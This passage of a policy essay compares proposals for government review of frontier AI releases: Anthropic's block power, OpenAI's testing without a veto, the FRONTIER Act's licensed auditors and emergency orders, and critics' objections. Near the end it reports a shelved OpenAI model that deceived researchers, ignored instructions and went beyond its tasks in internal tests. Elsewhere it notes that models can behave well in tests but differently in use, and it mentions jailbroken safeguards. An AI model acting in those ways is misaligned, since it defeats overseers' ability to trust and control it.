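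The FAA had spent about five years certifying the 737 MAX but missed the danger. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had failed to pass on important information. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, but didn't tell the FAA. Both problems later contributed to the crashes.

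The investigators also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. Theirs was a partisan staff report, but an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached some of the same conclusions. The audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's delegated staff weren't independent enough.

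The evaluators Anthropic proposes would have an advantage over Boeing's because they wouldn't work for the developer. But if the developer chose and paid them, they would have a reason to avoid upsetting it. Paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random are therefore much more important than they appear in Anthropic's framework, which lists them only as possibilities.

Evaluators also depend on what the company tells them. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't share the result, and the House investigators concluded that it had no duty to. A ban on false statements wouldn't have required it to either. Anthropic's framework would do better because it requires risk reports to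 give a representative picture of what the developer knows.

The MAX also shows how a company can understate a change to an existing product. It was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. In 2013, Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. AI developers could similarly call a new model a minor update. Anthropic's rule on when a model needs a new system card initially leaves that judgment to the developer.

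Penalties were another weakness. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle FAA cases over earlier problems. It had made more than $80 billion in gross profits during roughly the period when most of the violations occurred. The settlement allowed for another $24 million in penalties, but the FAA hadn't pursued them even though Boeing had missed some of its obligations, according to a 2019 Washington Post story that the investigators cite. Anthropic's revenue-linked fines would be harder to ignore if officials were willing to impose them.

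The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and returned the power gradually (FAA, 2026). From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates in alternating weeks for some aircraft, and the FAA found comparable production quality in both sets. In July 2026 it gave the job back to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. An AI agency could test private evaluators the same way, by having government scientists repeat some of their work. However, the FAA's comparison covered finished aircraft, and the MAX crashed because of its design. The comparison doesn't show that manufacturers can safely help approve their own designs, and approving designs is closer to what an AI evaluator would do.

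The 737 MAX crashes are a weak argument against regulating aircraft. They were shocking partly because flying had become so safe, and the FAA had the power to ground the plane. But it used that power only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. Legal authority is of limited use to officials who don't understand the product, so the argument for a power to block also supports giving CAISI the money to run its own tests.

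### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Some critics think Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), by which he meant frightening the government into adopting rules that would keep smaller rivals out of the market. He repeated the charge the day after Amodei's essay appeared.

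Anthropic has commercial interests here. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that the company filed a draft for a stock market listing in the same month. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the proposals as partly a way to build credibility and strengthen the company's position. In *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*, Newcomer and Dotan (2026) think the company is sincere, citing its long record of worrying about safety, but add that its position has helped it recruit researchers. The company could be both sincere and self-interested. Outsiders can't settle its motives, but they can work out who would bear the costs.

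In August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most capable models. This is a good answer for a start-up with $20 million in revenue, which the framework wouldn't cover.

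It is less convincing for a company just above the threshold. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion at the time, 130 times the $500 million cut-off. If compliance cost $5 million a year, an invented figure, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company that meets the revenue test and less than 0.01% for Anthropic. Even 1% probably wouldn't keep a serious competitor out.

A block could hurt a small developer much more than the paperwork would. When Fable 5 went offline in June, Anthropic could still sell its older models. A small developer with only one competitive model might lose most of its business if that model were offline for 18 days, as Fable 5 was. Short deadlines and quick appeals therefore matter more to small developers than to large ones.

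Sacks predicts "long queues" for approval and calls the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, even though big chains probably comply more easily. The comparison favours Kahn's side because restaurants are cheap to open. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so losing even one competitor would matter.

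Some evidence also suggests that strict rules don't simply suit the largest companies. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that would require independent tests every six months and public reports, and would let the attorney general sue. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). If the stricter version mainly protected the largest companies, OpenAI should have wanted it too.

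Third Way's broader scope would cover a small company with a dangerous model, but it would also burden some of the companies that Sacks says he wants to protect.

The accusation is most persuasive for open models. Anthropic's thresholds treat open and closed models alike, but one ground for a block is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A closed model can pass because its developer runs classifiers on its own servers. An equally capable open model might fail because people who download it can remove its protections. That is a legitimate safety concern, but closed-model companies such as Anthropic would also benefit if the government kept free alternatives off the market.

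Amodei has said he wants rules that leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks, but the framework doesn't explain how. Foreign models make this harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but the US then had no detailed safety standards for its own models. Even with such standards, a ban on a foreign model would mostly affect law-abiding American businesses, because anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

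## The case for independent evaluation without a prior veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), published eight days before Amodei called for a power to block releases, proposes compulsory federal testing without that power. Government scientists would evaluate the most capable models before release, and developers would still decide whether to release them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have since introduced a bill that would have private auditors do most of the evaluating. The bill would give the commerce secretary an emergency power but wouldn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

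### OpenAI's proposal

CAISI would test what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how risky the product is with those safeguards on. Clear thresholds would determine when a new version needs another test. CAISI could recommend changes. The developer could reject them but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set CAISI a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

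OpenAI wants checks between releases too. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. CAISI-certified organisations would periodically assess the most advanced developers, looking first at recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of later AI) and powerful models in internal use. Tests tied to a public release come too late to cover some of this activity. For instance, Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

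A bad result would have no direct legal effect. OpenAI relies instead on publicity, liability for severe harm, and a rule that federal agencies can use only models that have been through a recognised evaluation. As written, that rule excludes only untested models, so it would put more pressure on a company that wanted to skip the test than on one whose model did badly.

The blueprint says little about why CAISI shouldn't have a veto. It states that developers should remain responsible for release decisions and warns against "a single institutional gatekeeper". Yet OpenAI also writes that no one lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation. If each company decides when to release its own models, companies will largely set that pace. OpenAI could reply that Congress would pass stricter rules if CAISI's findings warranted them, but Congress is slow.

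Under the same proposal, developers could share a model with independent researchers and other testing partners before or during CAISI's review. By contrast, the White House asked OpenAI in September to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary, Fatima Faisal Khan describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) Testing would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI offers no date or test for that. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. CAISI would develop the measures with the developers, using data they supply, so companies could strongly influence the definition of danger even if CAISI wrote it.

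### The June draft and the July bill

On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Trahan said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it would hold the most powerful systems accountable "without smothering American innovation". The draft also covered job retraining, cybersecurity and data centre cooling. Its main proposal for frontier models was to use licensed private auditors, or IVOs. IAPP's *A view from DC* traces the idea to an outside-audit requirement in an Illinois bill.

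The sponsors turned the frontier section into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), changed it substantially over seven weeks, and introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party.

| | June draft | July bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must hire an IVO | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
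| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Money for CAISI | $100 million a year for three years | None |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
| State laws | Overrides those aimed at AI model development, for three years | Overrides those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

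Smaller frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would still need a yearly compliance audit, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. An IVO also judges whether the framework is good enough, which is much more useful because a company can comply perfectly with a weak one. But a company with $4 billion in revenue could release a dangerous model without an IVO reviewing it.

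#### How an auditor gets and keeps a licence

An applicant would submit a plan to the under secretary. The plan would list the tests and benchmarks the applicant intends to use, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. It would also explain how the applicant would keep its methods up to date and check that developers fix problems. The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

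An IVO would lose its licence if it misled officials, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give the IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing.

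The standard that auditors apply is less reassuring. The bill counts a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. On a simple reading, a model passes if

*B* > *p* × *H*

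where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes easily. Many people would refuse that bet, especially since the developer would get a good share of the benefit and strangers would suffer most of the harm. The under secretary's regulations would have to deal with this, or two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

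#### What happens after a report

At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to fix, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a new report.

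The bill doesn't itself require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, skipping a report or misrepresenting the facts. A developer that openly refused to follow a recommendation would break none of those rules, although the under secretary's regulations could require some fixes.

### The 72-hour referral and the emergency order

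The IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of determining that one exists. This duty covers any catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", and the bill sets no limit on how long the IVO can take to make its determination.

The secretary could act on the referral or without one. The power covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so the secretary could stop a model before launch. The process has four steps:

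1. The secretary issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent. The order lasts 45 days at most.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, show the developer the information behind the order, and prove that the evidence supports it.
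3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. Each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it. The secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift an order, and three days to send any new order to Congress. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

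This is far better than the open-ended order Anthropic got in June, but it might not have got Anthropic into court any sooner. Judges couldn't review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order can last more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. If the secretary let it lapse, a court might never rule on whether it was justified. The secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary picks, would run the only hearing available in the meantime.

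The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might not have prevented either of June's interventions. Lutnick justified the Fable 5 order by the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the model, and his department could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk. The White House never claimed that its request about GPT-5.6 was binding, so a law that made such requests unenforceable would have changed little.

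### Should the developer pay its auditor?

The bill requires a developer to "retain" an IVO, so the developer would choose the IVO and presumably pay it. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill forbids payments that depend on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. It doesn't repeat those rules for IVOs, but the under secretary would write separate conflict-of-interest rules for them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent they are.

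Making developers pay for audits puts the cost on the companies that create the risk, and it prevents a future Congress from weakening the auditors by cutting their budget. A private auditor could also charge enough to hire people who would otherwise work at a frontier lab. Listed companies already pay the accountants who audit their books, and a large accounting firm has a reason not to go easy on a client because its reputation is worth more than any one client's business.

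But a large accounting firm has thousands of clients, while Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. If three IVOs shared five clients, an IVO that lost one would lose half or all of this business. That would make it hard for an auditor to fail a model.

The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would agree to audit a product that could do a trillion dollars of damage. But fear of lawsuits helps keep accountants careful, and under this bill a merely careless IVO would have little to lose except its licence. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but thinks oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

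Khan suggests rotating auditors or having someone other than the developer select them. She also questions whether private auditors are needed at all. Governments usually use them when officials have too many assessments to handle, and there are only five labs. But relying on government testers would again raise Sexton's worry about White House interference.

Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. If someone other than the developer assigned the auditors, as Anthropic has suggested, an IVO couldn't lose a client by writing a harsh report. The under secretary might be able to require this through the conflict-of-interest rules, but putting it in the bill would be safer.

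### Should anyone have to decide before release?

Evaluators are often unsure what their results mean. Anthropic called some of its own evidence about Mythos Preview noisy and subjective. An official with a veto would have to approve or block a model based on such evidence, and would get much more blame for approving a model that caused a disaster than for blocking one that would have been harmless. This would push officials towards blocking models. An adviser can report that a finding is uncertain without having to decide whether the model should be released.

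Officials who have no veto also can't offer approval as a favour or threaten to withhold it. Khan, who is mostly critical of OpenAI's design, accepts that preventing a single government censor from blocking a release is a legitimate aim. Developers sometimes act on advice alone. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after government testers broke them, although no law required it to.

Independent evaluation without a veto is more likely to work when the fix is cheap. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model and expects a rival to launch next week has a strong incentive to doubt a warning. Khan thinks disclosure and liability can work for most risks but not for the worst, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. Publishing a report that a model's safeguards don't work could even help attackers choose which model to use.

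OpenAI's deadline makes this worse, because CAISI would be most likely to miss it when several companies released models at once. Khan suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission.

The imaginary company Larkfield illustrates the disagreement. It agreed to train a new classifier after testers got past the safeguards on its model Heron. Suppose it had instead refused because a competitor was about to launch a similar model.

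If Heron needed approval, it would stay off the market until Larkfield fixed the safeguards or won an appeal. Under OpenAI's plan, Larkfield could release Heron on day 30 if it published CAISI's findings and its own response.

Under the FRONTIER Act, there might be no findings to publish yet, because an IVO reports at least every six months, not before each release. If the IVO did know about the weakness, it would have to judge whether Heron posed an imminent risk of an incident large enough to meet the bill's definition. If so, it would refer the case within 72 hours, and the secretary could stop the launch. If it expected hundreds of smaller break-ins, none causing close to $1 billion in damage, the bill's emergency power wouldn't apply and Larkfield could go ahead.

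So the lack of a veto matters only when a developer rejects a serious warning. Outsiders can't tell how often that happens now, because CAISI's advice to companies is mostly confidential. If CAISI's findings and the companies' responses were public, a few years of records would show whether developers usually listen. That is a good argument for starting with OpenAI's plan where the likely harm is limited and repairable, but a poor one for biological weapons, since ignoring even one warning could lead to thousands of deaths.

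### Prospects in Congress

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and science committees on the day sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a committee vote that month. He also wanted to add language on keeping models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

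Clearing committee wouldn't have guaranteed a floor vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act doesn't appear to have had a floor vote by early December either. If it isn't law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won both houses of the next Congress in November. This probably helps the idea of mandatory audits more than it helps this bill. The House Democrats' AI commission found the June draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass, partly because leading Democrats and some in the industry opposed it. A Democratic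 majority may want stricter testing than Obernolte's party would accept.

It may also object to overriding state laws. That clause of the July bill has no delayed start, so states would have to stop enforcing the rules it covers as soon as the bill passed. The under secretary would then have six months to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. The first report might not arrive for two years. Khan warned that OpenAI's blueprint, which would also override state laws on frontier safety, could leave this kind of gap.

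The audits themselves have support even within the AI industry. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed the requirement. Fathom (2026), an organisation that supports independent verification, called the bill the most complete federal framework for it yet. Some in the industry had complained about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, but six leading companies have since promised the White House to hire outside auditors. For them, a law would mainly add licences, published reports and penalties to that commitment.

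The president is probably the main obstacle. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto. Trump is more likely to sign a bill that requires audits than one that makes every frontier model wait for approval. Democrats would have to decide whether to accept an audit requirement or hold out for more.

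## The case against government review of releases

Some critics think no government office should approve AI models in advance, whatever its rules. But many of them dislike the improvised process of June 2026 even more, so they have asked Congress for some of the same protections that supporters of mandatory testing want.

### Capture, politics and delay

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a July commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that an agency with the power to approve models would probably bring regulatory capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty. A regulator is captured when it starts serving the companies it is supposed to control. Politicisation means officials reward friends and punish enemies. Londoño thinks the Food and Drug Administration has put some drugs through extra reviews for political reasons, and expects an AI agency to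 treat companies the administration dislikes the same way.

Yet the commentary concludes that the informal process may be worse than an "FDA for AI". In Londoño's view, the FDA is heavy-handed, but it must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress has defined its powers. In June, nobody outside the government knew what made a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. Londoño calls this a "licensing system in disguise" that companies can't trace or dispute.

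If FDA officials can order extra reviews for political reasons, a formal process doesn't guarantee fair treatment. It's easier to defend the more modest claim that a formal process at least leaves a record, which a company can use to show a court what happened.

Londoño also says the Fable affair showed that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The affair doesn't really support this, because government testers had worked on Fable 5 before its launch and the order came anyway. It shows instead that taking part in the tests did not protect Anthropic.

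The Center for Data Innovation's main worry in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) is delay. It cites the years that aircraft certification takes, although nobody has proposed anything close to that for AI. Its more troubling example is the mandatory prepublication review of books by former national security officials, a narrow process that has still led to years of disputes about delays and excessive cuts. In that process, as in the federal review of AI models, security agencies make judgments that outsiders can't fully check.

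In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a piece for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) expects mandatory vetting to harm innovation and competition while doing little for security.

In August, once it was clear that officials would keep their testing framework private, Londoño also argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that evaluations are meant to let outsiders trust a company's safety claims, and that outsiders have no reason to trust evaluators whose names, methods and criteria are secret. It's also unclear whether a developer would still be liable for a false safety claim that the government had accepted. Londoño would withhold only the details that could help an attacker.

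A secret review can still help officials secure government networks, but it won't help a hospital decide whether to trust the model.

### Dean Ball's "involuntary" licence

Dean Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and contributed to its AI Action Plan. He is now Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI. He was due to start on 6 July 2026, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), an announcement by FAI, the think tank where he had worked. He published his main critique, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, in late June, after accepting the job but before starting it. He wrote that it was not OpenAI's view, but OpenAI was then trying to get GPT-5.6 released, so it had a stake in his conclusions.

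When Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Ball argued that its voluntary tests would really be an involuntary licensing regime. A developer that expects trouble if it releases a model without the government's approval will wait for that approval, whatever the order says about licences. Ball thought the later treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. Mowshowitz also called the order a de facto licensing requirement in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, and Ropes & Gray warned clients in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary arrangements could "harden into de facto compliance expectations".

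Ball's main objection was that nobody knew how to get this licence. He believed even the administration didn't know which safeguards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Without a standard, officials would keep saying no. He also doubted they could write a good one soon, because they had fired CAISI's new director within days and had reportedly put its staff under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

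Ball's prediction of endless refusals was wrong, since both models were on general release within two weeks of his essay. But he was right that a standard was missing, and the process looks like a licence that each company has to negotiate for itself.

Ball's economic argument starts with the high cost of training a frontier model, much of which developers recover in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts 120 days, which is only a guess, GPT-5.6's 13-day preview used up about 11% of it, and a 30-day review would use up 25%. The actual loss is smaller than these percentages if all the leading developers must wait equally long, because each model then reaches the market later but keeps its lead for about as long. Case-by-case intervention is harsher because it can hit one developer while its competitors keep selling, as it did in June when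 Anthropic lost its best product.

Ball also thinks developers need large-scale public use to learn which safeguards work and which only get in the way. The government and a few large companies already have a lot of power, and he fears that only they will be able to use the best models.

He calls the risks that led to the interventions serious, says the administration was right that something must be done, and criticises the officials and outside allies who had spent the previous year playing down those risks.

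### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball would make federal law require leading developers to publish their safety frameworks, as they already do under state laws. Government-licensed private auditors would check that developers follow them. Different auditors could specialise in cyber risks, biological risks and the use of AI to build better AI. He thinks private organisations could pay experts more, get computing power faster and win more trust abroad than a federal agency could.

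Certification might be compulsory, or the government might encourage it by buying only from certified companies or protecting them from some lawsuits. Ball expects that an uncertified developer would struggle to find insurance or large corporate customers anyway. He is affiliated with Fathom, the organisation that supports independent verification. He wrote that the June draft of the Great American AI Act came very close to his proposal.

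Ball concedes that an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework is relying on a standard the company wrote. He thinks developers are currently the best people to write that standard, and that auditors will improve it with experience. The draft bill went further and had auditors judge the company's precautions, not just its compliance with the framework, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains.

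Before Ball joined the White House, he and Ramakrishnan gave more detailed reasons for regulating companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They criticise laws that apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Their main example is a California bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that gets better answers by using more computing power after a user asks a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

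It is also hard to say what counts as training. A developer may have to restart a failed run, or use one model to generate data for another. If an AI system discovers a more efficient design, a model built on that design might be very capable and still fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these problems by covering companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing.

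A rule that applies to companies can also cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. Encode, an advocacy group, quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use models internally. Extra barriers to release don't reduce those risks, and they make independent experts wait longer to study the model.

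This is a good case for auditing companies between releases, but someone would still have to make decisions about individual models. In June the alleged problem was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Even if licensed auditors had worked at Anthropic for years, someone would still have had to decide whether to keep the model online. Spending thresholds would also miss a small developer that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

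### What FDA-style approval assumes

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether requiring approval, as is done for drugs, could work for frontier models. The conference paper takes no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate medicines. Carpenter and Ezell both worked at Harvard, and Carpenter has written a history of drug regulation.

One definition of approval regulation is compulsory testing combined with a veto. In drug regulation, a company first tests a molecule on animals, then tests for basic toxicity, usually in healthy people, and then runs trials of safety and effectiveness in patients. It submits the results to the regulator, which decides whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, the regulator can ask for more studies, change the label's warnings or take the drug off the market.

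The tests and the veto reinforce each other. Drug companies test more carefully because the regulator probably demands more evidence than they would require themselves. They also want to stay on good terms with the regulator, because most of their future profits depend on drugs it hasn't approved yet.

Frontier developers would depend on a regulator in the same way, and more often. Carpenter and Ezell treat this dependence as an incentive to behave well. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes vetting, sees it as a way for an administration to extract concessions. The institute points to China, where a light registration rule for algorithms became a licensing system after regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology. Both effects are plausible, and the outcome depends largely on what officials are allowed to ask for.

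Approval works for drugs because several conditions hold that are easy to take for granted:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear product | A particular molecule, which the law defines | Fine-tuning or new software around a model can change its risks, so it's hard to say when it becomes a new product |
| A known firm | A sponsor that submits the application | The main developers are known, but customers also modify models and may know much less about them |
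| Measurable risk | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, that show up in trials with many patients | Some harms have never happened, and testers may have no basis for estimating their probability |
| Visible development and testing | Registered trials involving outside doctors and statisticians | Developers share limited information, and their records are inconsistent |
| Enforceable rules | Doctors and insurers help keep unapproved drugs out of the market | Small or foreign developers might escape notice |

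Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and measuring risk the greatest obstacles, and measuring risk is perhaps the more important. Testers tend to look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also behave well in a test but differently in use.

An unreleased model can be dangerous. A drug that fails in trials usually goes unused and hurts nobody, but thieves could steal an abandoned model and run it. A regulator that only checks models before release would not prevent this, so the paper raises the possibility of also requiring approval for large training runs.

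Regulators also need staff to check that companies do what they promised. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and there is no comparable workforce for AI. Even the FDA has trouble with follow-up. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. If officials cleared an AI model on condition of later tests, its developer could easily fail to complete them.

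However, Carpenter and Ezell say that their argument is not an "impossibility result", and some conditions have improved since they wrote. Only a handful of companies now lead the field, and they train their models in large data centres that are hard to hide. Models' hacking ability has become easier to measure, thanks to the British institute's long run of comparable tests. Approval based on cyber tests therefore looks much more feasible than it did in 2024. Loss of control is still much harder to measure than the risks that drug regulators deal with.

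Drug approval developed gradually. The 1906 federal law let officials remove most drugs only after they were on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove that a drug works followed in 1962. This history supports starting with lighter rules and learning from them. The paper gives the main reason for caution, which is that the worst AI risks might do irreversible damage while governments are still learning.

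### Open and foreign models

Domestic review of releases can't stop anyone from using a model already available elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* warns that even if American developers take part in the tests, other models may soon match theirs at hacking. Researchers have already used open models to reproduce the kind of reasoning Mythos used to find software flaws.

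This limits how long a delay can be useful, but some delays still help. If an equally capable open model will appear in six months, holding back an American model for 30 days gives defenders a month in which they have it and most attackers don't. Holding it back for nine months gives defenders at most six months of that advantage, and during the other three only law-abiding customers go without the model. A delay achieves nothing if attackers can already use an equivalent model.

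A reviewer should therefore compare each model with what is already available, and the gap in time has to be long enough for people to fix their software. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture Ball published in November 2026, describes how frontier AI systems found serious flaws in the internet's core infrastructure, which were disclosed in a wave that some call "Black October".

Officials could review American open models if they dropped the federal framework's exemption. Foreign developers are a harder problem, and Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement on rules matters far more for AI than for medicine. As an encouraging precedent, they point to European drug regulation, which was once laxer than American regulation and moved towards the stricter approach. But drug approval took most of a century to develop, and China has little reason to copy a rule that would slow down its own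 companies.

### When developers hold back their own models

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. People expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but in internal tests it didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

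OpenAI had already said in August that it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). No official is known to have ordered either step. Sceptics can fairly ask what government review would add if developers stop their own dangerous models.

One answer is that OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since few businesses want an assistant that lies to them and opens applications without permission. Waiting also cost the company relatively little, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, a week before. A company would have less commercial reason to shelve a model that obeys its users and is excellent at hacking, because customers would pay for it and most of the harm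 would fall on other people.

Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public in April is better evidence for the sceptics, because that model was valuable and worked well. But two months later the company and the government disagreed about whether Fable 5's protections were good enough, and a company's self-restraint can't settle such a disagreement.

It's also hard to know how common self-restraint is. The public hears about a shelved model if the company or a journalist reveals it, but nobody publishes a list of models that went on sale despite internal warnings. OpenAI also shelved its model three months after the government showed that it could take one off the market, so fear of another intervention may have played a part.

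If developers usually withhold their own dangerous models, a standing review would rarely need to block a release. That weakens both the case for review and the claim that it would do great damage.

### What sceptics and supporters both want

Londoño ends the July commentary by calling on Congress to create a "statutorily bound regime" that would apply only to significant risks and put real checks on regulators. According to the commentary, one advantage of formal vetting is that officials would have to give public reasons for a restriction and let companies and scientists challenge it. Sexton, who wants a mandatory gate, makes the same complaint about the current system, calling it "ad hoc governance". The more left-leaning Center for American Progress also describes the voluntary framework as a de facto licensing regime.

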